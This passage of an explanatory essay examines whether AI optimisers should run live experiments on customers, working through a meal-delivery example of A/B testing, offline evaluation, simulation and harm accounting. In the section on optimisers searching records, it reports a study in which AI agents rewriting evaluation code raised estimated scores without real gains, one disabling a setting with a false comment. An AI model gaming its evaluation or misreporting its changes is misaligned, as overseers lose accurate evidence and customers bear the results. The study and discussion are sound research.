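# Should an AI Optimiser Be Allowed to Run Live Experiments on Customers, and Under What Governance?

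## Live experiments and the AI systems that run them

In a live experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns real orders or real people to either its existing way of doing something or a changed way, then compares the outcomes. The method comes from the same statistics as randomised medical trials. Online companies use it on a far larger scale because, once the software exists, each additional experiment costs them almost nothing. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 experiments a year, though the companies count them differently. Most customers never notice the experiments, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* (2025).

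Usually, people think of a change and decide whether to try it. Companies now also use AI optimisers, which look for ways to improve a stated measure, such as cost per order, by changing how an operation prices, routes or serves orders. Some of these systems test their own proposals on customers. Someone at the company has to decide whether to allow this and within what limits.

### How a live experiment works

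A hypothetical meal-delivery firm handles 40,000 orders a day. One order in ten arrives late, and the courier costs the firm 6 euros an order. The firm's AI optimiser proposes sending couriers with two orders per trip more often. The expected saving is 3% of courier costs, or 0.18 euros an order.

To find out whether the saving is real, the firm puts a tenth of its orders into a test. For each of those 4,000 daily orders, software in effect tosses a coin. About 2,000 land in the treatment group, where the new pairing rule applies, and about 2,000 in the control group, where the old rule still holds. No dispatcher, restaurant or customer has a say in which order goes where, and neither does the optimiser. (An optimiser with a free choice could put the short, easy trips in the treatment group, and the change would look good whatever it did.)

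Before the test starts, the firm writes down the metrics it will check. The primary metric is the measure that the change should improve, here courier cost per order. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount. The obvious one here is the share of late orders, with a limit of, say, one percentage point. If 10% of orders are late in the control group and more than 11% are late in the treatment group, the change fails, however much it saves. Two-order trips especially need such a limit because they save money by making one customer wait while the courier serves another. A firm that looked only at cost could call the test a success even if more food arrived late and cold.

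The music service Spotify requires guardrails in its experiments. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, and ones specific to the feature being tested. A typical problem they catch is a feature that draws people to one screen, as intended, but harms the rest of the product.

Writing the metrics down early also guards against picking a favourable one after seeing the results. The platforms that Kohavi and colleagues describe compute more than 1,000 metrics for every experiment. With the customary false-alarm rate of one in twenty, a change with no effect would still appear to move about 50 of them, so anyone looking for an apparent success would find one. Kohavi and colleagues advise agreeing on a few key measures, ideally one, and using the rest to work out why something happened.

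### What the coin toss buys

Now suppose the firm doesn't flip a coin. On Monday it switches all its orders to the new pairing rule, and over the following week late orders rise from 10% to 12%. The rule may have caused the increase, but so could something else, such as rain. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the change combined with the effect of everything else that shifted between the two periods, and it can't separate them.

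In meal delivery, factors other than the change being tested can have large effects on the results. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) lists weather and customer promotions as large influences on a delivery company's dispatch figures. *Using Back-Door Adjustment Causal Analysis to Measure Pre-Post Effects* (Cui, 2022), also from DoorDash, adds seasons, competitors' actions and marketing campaigns, and warns of "huge biases".

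Random assignment exposes both groups to the same rain, promotions, football matches and roadworks, including any the firm does not know about. The remaining difference between the groups comes from the change being tested and from chance, and anyone can calculate the typical size of the chance difference. If 10% of orders are late and each group has 2,000 orders a day, the typical chance difference in a single day is √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000), a little under one percentage point. Over fourteen days, it falls to about a quarter of a point. (The formula treats orders as independent, which is only roughly true on a wet Friday evening.) No such formula exists for the effect of weather or a rival's discount on a before-and-after comparison, and running that comparison for longer does not remove these effects, because a longer period includes more outside events.

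These experiments are reliable only if users are assigned to groups at random and in the intended proportions, which a company can check. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment that should have split its users evenly but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Even this small a gap would occur only about twice in a million tries if each user had an equal chance of joining either group, so the platform would throw the result out.

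Statistical correction can make a before-and-after comparison somewhat more reliable. When DoorDash found a critical bug in its mobile website, it fixed the bug at once instead of leaving half its customers with it to run a test. Cui then compared the fourteen days before the fix with the fourteen days after, and used figures from DoorDash's phone apps and desktop site to subtract changes that affected every platform at the same time. This is a sensible method for an urgent repair, but Cui concedes that the analyst has to know what to correct for. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) tested non-randomised methods of this sort against the results of 12 randomised studies of Facebook advertising, with 435 million observations. These methods often gave different answers from the randomised studies, even with that much data.

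In meal delivery, the treatment and control groups share the same couriers, so what happens to the treatment group can affect the control group even when the groups are randomised. Statisticians call this interference, and a delivery firm has to account for it when designing tests.

### When the system runs its own tests

Automatic optimisers long predate today's AI. Older ones adjust numerical settings within ranges that an engineer has fixed, while a system that contains a language model can also write the change itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, which presents a YouTube system that promotes its own candidate changes to live experiments.

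By 2020, the large platforms were already automatically widening tests in stages and stopping bad ones, with no human involved. People still came up with the changes to test and decided what to do with the results. An AI assistant does not have to change this division of work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, which fetches results, checks them and diagnoses anomalies, but leaves the decision to launch to the experimenters. Nearly half of all requests to the agent simply ask for results, although its builders had expected demand for automated decisions and even automatically generated ideas.

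An optimiser that runs its own tests proposes a change, launches the test, reads the result and proposes again. *Automating the Experimentation Lifecycle with Kiro, AWS DevOps Agent, and LaunchDarkly*, a reference design published by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes this loop. A team sets a goal, such as getting 10% more shoppers to put something in the basket. An AI agent then runs on a schedule, and each time it starts a new experiment, builds on a finished one, or waits. To start one, it looks through the shop's code for a change that might help, has a coding tool write it, and splits 10% of traffic evenly between the old and new versions. If the new version wins, the agent extends it to 20%, 30% and 40% of users and then to everyone, while separate software monitors the error rate and reverses the change if errors rise. If the new version loses, the agent records the result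 and uses it to choose what to try next. The loop doesn't pause for a person unless something goes wrong.

In the August 2026 demonstration, the agent tried moving a button and then recolouring it, but neither worked. It then added a button to the product listing page, and that version won. Because the shoppers were simulated, the demonstration shows that the loop works but provides little evidence of how real customers would fare in it.

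A manager who approves a loop does so before people or the system have come up with most of the changes it will test. The manager can therefore review only the loop's goal and limits, whereas with an ordinary test they could look at the change itself and ask who it might harm.

AI tools for running experiments are already ordinary commercial products. Optimizely's *From ideation to results* advertises agents for every stage of an experiment and claims that teams using them run 78.7% more experiments. AB Tasty sells an agent that covers experiments from hypothesis to analysis. These are vendors' own descriptions, and the number of experiments doesn't measure whether customers benefited. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports a different source of demand, describing a product for live tests that compare versions of AI agents.

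Companies have also built their own systems. *AgentX* (2026) presents a pipeline that uses live test results to take recommender changes from idea to deployment. In *A/B Agent* (2026), the video company Kuaishou used a tenth of its real traffic for each round of tests. Smaller operators can do this too. EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes a former e-commerce chief executive whose home-built agents generated, ran and analysed seven tests. All seven won, compared with a usual win rate of about 30%. At that rate, seven wins in a row would happen about twice in ten thousand attempts, so either the ideas were unusually good or the bar for a win was unusually low.

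### Three proposals and a dilemma

The meal-delivery firm spends 240,000 euros a day on couriers. If two-order trips do save 3% of that, they are worth 7,200 euros a day, or about 2.6 million a year. The optimiser has also proposed testing a different delivery fee and a different courier bonus. All three experiments have the same statistical design, with two groups, random assignment and a primary metric, but they affect people very differently. Pairing orders may delay a customer's meal by ten minutes. A fee test charges some customers more than others for the same service, and a bonus test changes what some couriers earn for the same work.

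A price test can go badly wrong in public even when the assignment is random. From 2023 the grocery-delivery company Instacart let retailers show shoppers different prices for the same item at random. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found the same carton of eggs, from one shop, at five prices between 3.99 and 4.79 dollars, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did, CTV News reported, and Instacart had earlier said on its website that shoppers were unaware of the tests. It dropped the service in December 2025. Retailers ran these tests with an AI-driven pricing tool, but an optimiser that controls the fee could come to run the same experiment on its own.

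The case against letting the optimiser experiment on customers starts with how often changes fail. At Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, about two-thirds of promising ideas did not improve the metric they aimed at, and in search, which engineers had already tuned for years, 80–90% did not. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports a win rate of about 12% in the divisions that run most of the company's experiments. A change that fails to help is often harmless, and a firm whose routing has had less attention may do better than these companies. Still, the firm knows before it starts that the customers in the treatment group, who did not volunteer, will probably not benefit from the change and may be worse off.

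But any change the firm makes is imposed on some customers, whether or not it is tested first. If two-order trips raise the share of late orders from 10% to 13%, a two-week test on 2,000 orders a day makes 840 extra customers wait. A launch on all 40,000 daily orders makes 1,200 extra customers wait on the first day, and the firm may then wrongly attribute the delays to rain for weeks. Stopping all changes would spare those customers, but the firm would give up the saving of 7,200 euros a day, if it is real, and every proposal that would have delivered food sooner. The existing pairing rule deserves no special preference, since quite possibly nobody ever tested it either.

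In Rydberg's rough calculation, a team that ships ten features a quarter, half of them bad, would ship forty with AI help, and the number of bad ones would rise from five to twenty. (The 50% rate is an assumption for illustration, and Spotify sells the testing platform that would catch the bad features.) The firm would then have more need of live tests, but its customers could go through forty experiments a quarter instead of ten. If the optimiser runs the loop, there may be nobody at the firm who thought about any of those experiments before they began.

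## Deciding whether offline testing is enough

Offline testing means judging a change from past records, simulation or sample cases before any customer meets it. If the firm can settle a proposal this way, no customer has to wait longer for dinner as part of a live test. Schultzberg writes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a post on Spotify's engineering blog, that offline testing takes hours, while a live test often takes days or weeks. But an offline result is only a prediction of what customers and couriers will do, and the firm has to know how far to trust it.

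### Replaying past orders

The easiest method is replay, in which the firm runs last month's orders through the new pairing rule and records which ones it would have paired. In an afternoon, the firm can learn how often the rule pairs orders and whether it ever makes senseless pairings, such as a pizza and a curry from opposite ends of the city. It can also estimate from the map how far the couriers would have ridden. Engineers can add a fixed set of awkward cases, such as a restaurant that always runs late.

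*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind for AI systems that read insurance claims. Each candidate first runs on a fixed set of cases with known answers (fifty in their invented example), and only a clear winner goes on to about a tenth of live traffic. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, which has an interest in such systems, but they concede that fixed cases only test a change "on cases we already understand".

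Replay can't show what would have happened under a different decision, because the firm knows only the outcome of the decision that the old rule made. If a courier carried an order alone and delivered it in 28 minutes, nobody knows how long the customer would have waited had the courier stopped for a second order first. The firm can measure the detour on a map, but it can't tell how long the second kitchen would have delayed the courier.

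### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates, from records of past decisions, how a different decision rule would have done. It works if the old rule sometimes made the decision that the new rule would make, at random and with a known probability. The basic formula, inverse-propensity weighting, is:

estimate = average over past orders of (new rule's probability ÷ old rule's probability) × outcome

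Both probabilities refer to the decision that the old rule actually made for that order.

Suppose the old rule paired 10% of eligible orders at random. Of 1,000 eligible orders, couriers carried 100 in pairs, and 12 of those arrived late. They carried the other 900 singly, and 90 arrived late. To estimate lateness under a new rule that pairs every eligible order, analysts give each paired record a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and each single record a weight of 0. The estimated late share is 10 × 12 ÷ 1,000, or 12%.

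The optimiser proposes a milder change, say pairing 40% of eligible orders. Each paired record then gets a weight of 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1) and each single record a weight of two-thirds (0.6 ÷ 0.9), which gives an estimated late rate of (48 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 10.8%. That is 0.6 of a percentage point above the old rule's 10.2%, within the guardrail of one point.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. With 1,000 records, the 10.8% has a typical chance error of about 1.5 points, which is bigger than the guardrail. The firm would want 100,000 records, which would reduce the error to 0.15 points. If the old rule had paired only 1% of orders, each of the ten paired records in the sample of 1,000 would count a hundred times in the estimate for pairing everything, and one more late delivery among them would raise that estimate by ten points.

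If dispatchers switched pairing off whenever it rained, the old probability of pairing in the rain would be zero, the fraction would be undefined, and the firm would have no evidence about pairing in the rain, however many records it kept. Many real rules have this problem in all conditions because they involve no randomness. For example, a rule that pairs two orders whenever their restaurants share a street gives every order a pairing probability of zero or one. To use this method, the firm must have made some of its past choices at random, which amounts to having already run a small live experiment.

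There are ways to fill the gap, but they rely on guesswork. *GrowthHacker* (Wu, Herlihy and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The direct method fits a model that predicts the outcome of any decision, then averages the predictions over the decisions that the new rule would make. It gives a figure for rain by extrapolating from dry evenings. The doubly robust method starts from the same model and uses the weighted records to correct its errors, so it is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. In the rain there are no paired records to correct with, so the figure again depends on the model alone.

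Even perfect records can't show how orders would affect one another if pairing became more common. Each record comes from a city where couriers carried 10% of eligible orders in pairs. At 40%, more couriers might be free and single orders might arrive sooner, or couriers might bunch up at a few restaurants and everybody's food might arrive later. The formula changes how much each past order counts, but not its delivery time. It therefore estimates the effect of pairing one more order at the old rate, while the firm wants to know what happens when pairing is common. A live test has the same weakness if both groups share couriers, but the firm can design the test to limit it.

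Old records can rank two candidates surprisingly well. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) finds that a live test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison, even though offline estimates are much less accurate than live ones. Offline, both algorithms are scored on the same records, so an unlucky batch lowers both scores and the error largely cancels when they are compared. A live test tries each algorithm on different customers, so its errors don't cancel in this way. The weighting used in offline estimates can also make a live test more precise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports that it substantially reduces the error in the measured difference when the old and new rules make mostly similar decisions.

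### When the optimiser searches the records itself

An AI optimiser can score thousands of candidates in a night, which makes the winner's score less believable. Suppose it tries 100 pairing rules that are exactly as good as the old one, each scored with an independent chance error of 1.5 points. The top scorer will look nearly four points better than the old rule by chance alone. The firm can guard against this by scoring the winner again on records the optimiser was never given.

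It should also keep the optimiser away from the evaluation code. Wu and colleagues let AI agents rewrite off-policy evaluation code in 648 runs, using four agent set-ups. The best set-up achieved what they count as a positive outcome 78% of the time. In the 15 test programs behind that figure, a positive outcome meant that the estimated value of a decision rule rose, which can happen without the rule improving. In one group of advertising-auction programs, the direct method's estimates rose by 8–14% while the on-policy figure, which needs no such estimation, did not change.

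Some of the agents' mistakes neither stopped the program nor triggered a warning. In one run, an agent disabled a setting and left a comment that this section of the code did not use it. The section did use it, and the direct method's error rose by 177%. Wu and colleagues didn't compare any of the results with a live test, so the study shows that agents can operate these tools but provides little evidence on whether they make better decisions with them.

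### Simulated cities and simulated customers

A delivery simulator models a whole evening, in which orders come in, kitchens cook, couriers ride, and the pairing rule decides who carries what. Because the simulated customers share couriers, a trip that ties up one courier can delay somebody else's meal, which makes a simulator the cheapest method that can show interference. The firm can also simulate rain whenever it wants. But a simulator can't produce behaviour that its builders left out. If they assumed that couriers accept every two-order trip, it will never show couriers refusing one. The firm can check a simulator against past evenings and, better, against the results of past live tests.

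Companies have begun using language models to simulate customers and predict what they will choose. The model gets a profile (such as a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics), a screen, and a question such as whether this person would click. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried this on 67 marketing tests that a large online shop had already run on real people. For each test, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant, and showed each one both versions.

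The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 57% of the time, and the real effects were so small that repeating the human experiment would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. The simulated customers also leaned towards positive answers, which helps when most real effects are positive. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of any signal. On whether to launch, reject or call the result inconclusive, the simulation matched the real test 41% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

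The simulated customers also reacted much more strongly than real customers did. Hut and Masoero reduced this exaggeration by having the model predict behaviour from the period before each test, for which the true figures were known, and learning a correction from its errors. On 16 tests, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. This corrects the size of the predicted effects but doesn't show that their direction is right.

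*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar hit rate at Shopify, which runs software for online shops. In under an hour, AI shoppers browsed the old and new designs of 20 shops and matched the direction of the real change in how often people added items to the basket 69% of the time. Random guessing would match 14 or more of the 20 shops about 6% of the time. The comparison was also easier, because the real figures compared each shop before and after its redesign, without randomisation, and the team kept only shops where the rate had measurably changed. Accuracy depended heavily on good profiles, and the correlation between predicted and real changes fell from 0.64 to 0.27 when the profiles were borrowed from similar shops.

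Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out what has to be true for AI answers to stand in for human ones. The AI doesn't need to behave like people. It is enough that analysts can convert its answers into human behaviour with a formula learned from tests on people, provided two conditions hold:

- **Surrogacy.** The AI's answer captures everything about the change that affects people. Once the analyst knows that answer and the person's profile, knowing which version the person saw adds nothing. If real customers resent a new fee in a way that the AI customer doesn't register, this condition fails.
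- **Comparability.** The conversion learned from the earlier tests still holds for the new one.

Past tests can disprove surrogacy, but only a test on people can show whether its conditions hold for a truly new change. Persson and colleagues describe a test on AI answers as "correct only by assumption" and a test on humans as correct by design.

The method was tried on 417 headline tests from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Headlines phrased as questions got fewer clicks. The AI's raw predictions also showed a drop, but it was only 39% as large as the actual one. The two most flexible conversion formulas raised that to between 60% and 70%, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

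None of this helps much with two-order trips. The delay from pairing orders arises on the road, and a simulated customer can't react to it until somebody supplies its length. The framework also assumes that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Simulation suits a fee better, because customers see the fee on a screen and decide. But Hut and Masoero warn that if simulations are used to choose which ideas get a live test, ideas that would help people the model represents badly, such as infrequent customers, may never get one. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a more modest use, which is to keep the human test and use the AI's predictions to reduce the number of people it needs.

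### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new system receives live orders and makes decisions in real time, but couriers carry out only the old system's decisions. This takes more work than the other methods, because engineers have to connect the new system to live data and keep it running at full speed on a Friday evening. The engineers learn whether its decisions arrive in time, how it handles a restaurant closing mid-shift, and how often it disagrees with the old system. Dispatchers can read a sample of the disagreements and look for foolish decisions. The optimiser can't have tuned its proposal to these orders, because customers hadn't placed them when it made the proposal.

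Shadow running still gives no outcomes, because the system's decisions don't change when meals arrive or what fees customers see. Its early choices also don't affect its later ones. Suppose that at 19:05 it would send a courier on a two-order trip lasting until 19:40. The real courier carries one order and is free at 19:20, so the shadow system then plans with a courier who, under its own plan, would still be delivering.

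### A rule for shipping, testing or killing

All these methods produce a score, and the firm has to decide when a score is good enough to launch on. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proposes a rule for products built on language models, where the offline score comes from an eval (a test on sample tasks that another AI often grades). The arithmetic works for any offline score, including a simulated delay.

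The rule depends on how likely a change is to do no good, or do harm, given its offline score. To estimate this, the firm needs a history of similar changes for which it has both offline and live results. Schultzberg's example is an AI agent for customer support with 200 past changes. The eval measures the share of sample replies that resolve the problem correctly, and the live outcome is the share of real problems that stay resolved for a week without a human stepping in.

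The firm defines the class of changes before it looks at any results. It then measures how well offline effects have predicted live effects within that class, correcting for noise in both. In the worked case, 80% of the observed variation in eval effects and 50% of the observed variation in live effects is real, and the rest is measurement error. The eval explains 60% of the real variation in live effects, but an uncorrected calculation gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 60%, or 24%. A team that skipped the correction might discard a useful eval.

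Next, the firm uses the relationship to predict the live effect of a change. In the worked case, each extra point on the eval adds about 0.09 of a point to the expected live effect. A change that scores +2.94 has an expected live effect of about +0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the distribution is normal, there is a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative.

If the firm will accept at most a 10% risk, it can ship any change that scores above +2.94 without a live test. It kills any change that scores below −3.02, because such a change has less than a 10% chance of helping, and live-tests everything in between. Under this rule, the firm ships about 14% of changes, kills about 6%, and live-tests the other 80%. So even an eval that explains 60% of the variation, which is a lot, lets the firm skip only one live test in five.

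### How the rule can go wrong

Schultzberg also applied the rule to 183 headline changes from Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was clicks. Both were measured precisely, yet the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The threshold for shipping without a live test was 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline needed a live test. The judge may well have rated clarity accurately, but clarity wasn't what made people click, and checking the judge's ratings against human ones would not have revealed that.

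A biased judge can do more damage than an irrelevant one. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers from either. It therefore passes 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Grading more answers with the same judge makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To find the bias, people have to grade a sample from both versions. Schultzberg also cites evidence that AI judges favour their own writing, which is a good reason not to let the model that proposes a change grade it.

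The history can also mislead. Suppose pairing changes usually do well both offline and live, fee changes usually do badly on both, and the offline score doesn't predict live results within either kind. If the firm pools the two kinds, the score will still appear to predict live results. In an example Schultzberg constructed, the offline score explains 81% of the variation in live results across the pool and none within either kind. A history limited to changes that passed an offline check is also misleading, because the noise correction can then make a moderate relationship look perfect.

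A small history of changes is risky to rely on even when the data is clean. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, a rule based on 100 changes exceeded the limit 20% of the time, and one based on 400 changes exceeded it 6% of the time. A firm that has run only a dozen live tests can't use the rule yet.

### Auditing what ships without a test

Once the firm starts shipping changes based on offline scores alone, it stops collecting live results for those changes, so it won't find out if high scores stop leading to better deliveries. An AI optimiser makes that more likely, because it keeps searching for changes that raise the score and may find some that do so without improving deliveries.

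The remedy is the audit experiment, which tests live a random sample of the changes that would otherwise ship on offline evidence alone. The sample has to be random because a team that picks its own audits will tend to pick the changes it feels sure of.

Schultzberg simulated a firm that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, the changes with the largest gains on the eval stop producing real gains. Without audits, the firm keeps shipping about 19 changes a period, and 31% of them do harm or no good, although the promised maximum is 10%. The firm continues its live tests on middling changes, but they reveal the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs. When the firm audits 40% of the changes it would have shipped, it detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it begins. Bad launches after the problem begins fall from 59 to 23 per run.

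Auditing 40% of changes gives up a good part of the saving, and Schultzberg doesn't settle what share is best. A firm that ships many changes can audit a smaller fraction and still collect enough results. The audits needn't delay launches, because the firm can launch a change and keep a small share of orders on the old version for comparison.

### How much live evidence to buy

For changes that offline evidence can't settle, the firm can still choose how many people to involve. Persson and colleagues give a formula for the size of a human pilot that backs up an AI-simulated test:

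expected loss = (pilot size × cost per person in the pilot) + (people affected by the launch × loss per person if the launch is wrong × chance of a wrong estimate)

A larger pilot raises the first part and lowers the second, because the estimate is less likely to be off by enough to matter to the decision.

Take the delivery fee, and count orders instead of people. Suppose a new fee would apply to a million orders before anyone reviewed it, a wrong fee would lose the firm 0.10 euros an order, and each order in the pilot costs 0.20 euros in refunds, support calls and lost goodwill. With invented chances of error, the sums look like this:

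| Orders in pilot | Pilot cost (euros) | Chance of a wrong estimate | Expected launch loss (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| 60,000 | 12,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Of these, the pilot of 20,000 orders is the best. If a wrong fee would lose 1 euro an order instead of 0.10, the largest pilot would be by far the best, costing 52,000 euros in total against 104,000 for the middle one. Persson and colleagues add that the pilot should be larger for more novel changes, because past tests are a poorer guide to them. For a minor change with strong offline checks, it may be best to run no pilot. For a novel change with high stakes, they would test almost entirely on people and use the AI only as a source of ideas.

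The formula accounts for harm to customers only if the firm includes it in the cost per person. If the firm counts only the refunds it pays, large pilots will look cheap.

### Choosing for the three proposals

Put together, these methods suggest an order of work for each proposal:

1. Replay it, and simulate or shadow-run it if the tools exist. Reject or revise anything that breaks, or that already exceeds a guardrail offline. This costs customers nothing.
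2. Check whether the old rule ever made the proposed decision at random, in all the conditions that matter. If it didn't, off-policy evaluation can't support a launch.
3. Ask whether the change affects people outside it, for instance through shared couriers. If it does, neither past records nor AI customers can support a launch, and a simulator can do so only if it has predicted earlier live tests well.
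4. Count the comparable past changes with both offline and live results. With a few hundred, apply the ship/test/kill rule at a risk limit fixed in writing, and audit a random share of what ships.
5. For whatever remains, weigh the cost of a wrong launch against the cost of a pilot.

Two-order trips pass the first step. The reweighted records suggest that late orders would rise by 0.6 of a point, which is within the guardrail. But the records cover only dry evenings in a city where pairing was rare, so the proposal still needs a live test. The firm can compare the result with the offline estimate. After a few hundred tests of similar changes, it might well ship a small adjustment to the pairing rule based on the offline score alone.

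The delivery fee fails at the second step if the firm has always charged everyone the same. If fees have varied with distance or time of day, the records mix the effect of the fee with the effect of living far away or ordering late. The firm could use AI customers to weed out a confusing fee screen, but on the evidence from Amazon's researchers, it shouldn't rely on them to estimate how many orders it would lose by raising the fee. The lack of a reliable offline estimate doesn't by itself justify a live test, which would charge some people more than others for the same delivery, and the firm may decide to go without the answer.

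For the courier bonus, the records are probably misleading. Firms tend to raise bonuses on busy nights, so the records show high bonuses alongside late deliveries. A bonus offered to some couriers may also draw them onto shifts that others would have worked, which is another case of interference. The firm can use replay to calculate what the new bonus would have cost if every courier had worked the same hours as before, but the new bonus is meant to change those hours.

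## Counting the costs to customers and staff

Two-order trips still need a live test, which may make some dinners late and will change couriers' working days. Before anyone approves the test, the firm should list who could be worse off, estimate by how much, and compare the total with the harm from launching the change untested.

For each group of people, the estimate is:

expected harm = people or orders affected × extra chance of harm × cost of each harm

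The design of the test gives the first number. The firm is running the test partly to find the second, so it has to start with an offline estimate and add a pessimistic one. The third is often the hardest because, although the finance department knows what a refund costs, the firm receives no bill for harms such as a cold dinner.

### Who might pay

| Who | What a test may cost them | Where to find a figure |
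|---|---|---|
| Customers in the treatment group | Late or cold food, a higher fee | Offline estimates, the size of the fee change |
| Customers in the control group | Slower food, if tested trips tie up shared couriers | A simulator, earlier tests |
| Couriers | Lower or less steady pay, harder trips, worse ratings | Each courier's earnings per hour and per week |
| Support staff and dispatchers | More complaints, more problems to fix by hand | Calls per late order, minutes per call |
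| Restaurants | Finished meals going cold on the counter, bad reviews | Pick-up delays, ratings |
| The firm | Refunds, lost customers, delayed savings | Its own accounts |

### The sums for two-order trips

Suppose the test runs for 14 days and puts 5% of all orders, or 28,000, in the treatment group. If the new pairing rule raises the share of late orders from 10% to 12%, the test causes 560 extra late deliveries. Applying the rule to all orders would cause 800 a day. A rise to 12% breaks the firm's guardrail, so the firm would reject the rule, having learned this by making 560 more deliveries late.

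If the rule saves money without making food late, the cost of testing is the savings the firm forgoes. Using the rule on all orders would save 7,200 euros a day, but for two weeks the firm uses it only on the 5% in the treatment group. It gives up 7,200 × 14 × 0.95, or about 96,000 euros.

To weigh late orders against savings, the firm has to put a price on each late order. Suppose it is 12 euros: 3 for the refund, 1 for support time, and 8 for the customer's spoiled evening and the orders they don't place afterwards. The 8 euros is the least certain figure, but the firm could estimate it from what customers pay for priority delivery, or from whether customers in past tests ordered less often after a delay. At 12 euros per late order, a bad launch does 9,600 euros of harm a day and saves 7,200, a net loss of 2,400 a day, or 96,000 over 40 days. So if the rule is as likely to be bad as good,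 the test is worth its cost when a bad launch would otherwise run for more than about 40 days.

Nobody knows before the test how large the rise will be, so the firm should repeat the calculation for values other than two points, starting with the offline estimate of 0.6 of a point.

| Rise in late orders | Extra late orders in the test | Extra late orders per day after launch | Cost per late order that cancels the saving (euros) |
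|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 168 | 240 | 30.00 |
| 2 points | 560 | 800 | 9.00 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 2,000 | 3.60 |

At 12 euros per late order, launching is well worth it in the mildest case and not worth it in the other two. If the firm counted only the 4 euros it pays in refunds and support, it would also launch in the middle case.

### Who bears the harm

All these sums count the 560 late dinners as the same loss whoever gets them. Suppose a tenth of orders go to outlying districts, where a second stop adds the most time, and lateness there rises from 10% to 25%. Those districts then account for 420 of the 560 extra late deliveries, and lateness elsewhere rises by only about half a point. The average rise is still two points, but a small group of customers gets much worse service, and after a launch they would get it every day. Random assignment doesn't spread the harm evenly within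 the treatment group, so the firm has to break the results down by district and time of day to see who is harmed most.

The harm also depends on who is waiting. A late meal is a nuisance for someone who has other food at home, but it can be dangerous for a diabetic customer who has already taken insulin for it.

The unit of assignment also affects how late dinners are spread among customers. If the software randomly assigns 5% of orders to the new rule, a customer who orders every evening for two weeks will on average have less than one order in the treatment group. If it assigns 5% of customers instead, 5% of these regulars will get the new rule on all 14 evenings and the rest will never get it. The expected number of late dinners is the same in both designs, but the second concentrates them on fewer customers.

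A count of late orders also excludes delays that stay within the promised time. If the average order in the treatment group takes two minutes longer, customers wait an extra 930 hours in total, most of which is not counted in the guardrail metric.

The saving needs the same scrutiny, because the 0.18 euros the firm saves on each order is money it no longer pays couriers. If 2,000 couriers each carry 20 orders a day at 6 euros an order, each earns 120 euros a day, and a 3% saving cuts that by 3.60 euros. A courier who finishes sooner and uses the time for other paid work may lose nothing, but one who waits unpaid for the next order bears the whole loss. The primary metric, courier cost per order, improves in both cases. Most of the 96,000 euros the firm gives up by testing first is money couriers still earn during the test.

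### Prices and lost trust

If a test raises the fee from 3.00 to 3.50 euros on 28,000 orders and everyone still orders, customers pay 14,000 euros more, which the firm's accounts record as a gain. The firm knows exactly how much extra each customer paid, so it can refund the money afterwards, whereas it can't undo the delivery of a cold dinner. People who decided not to order because of the higher fee get nothing back, and the firm may not know who they are.

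The greater harm may be lost trust. Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, lost trust in December 2025, when its price tests became news. It had paid $59 million in 2022 for Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Instacart advertised that the software could raise a retailer's grocery sales by 1–3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2–5%. It called the price changes each shopper would see "negligible".

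Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an attempt to measure those changes. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union to recruit 437 volunteers. Most joined a video call, where they all added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed only 193, from five Safeway and Target shops.

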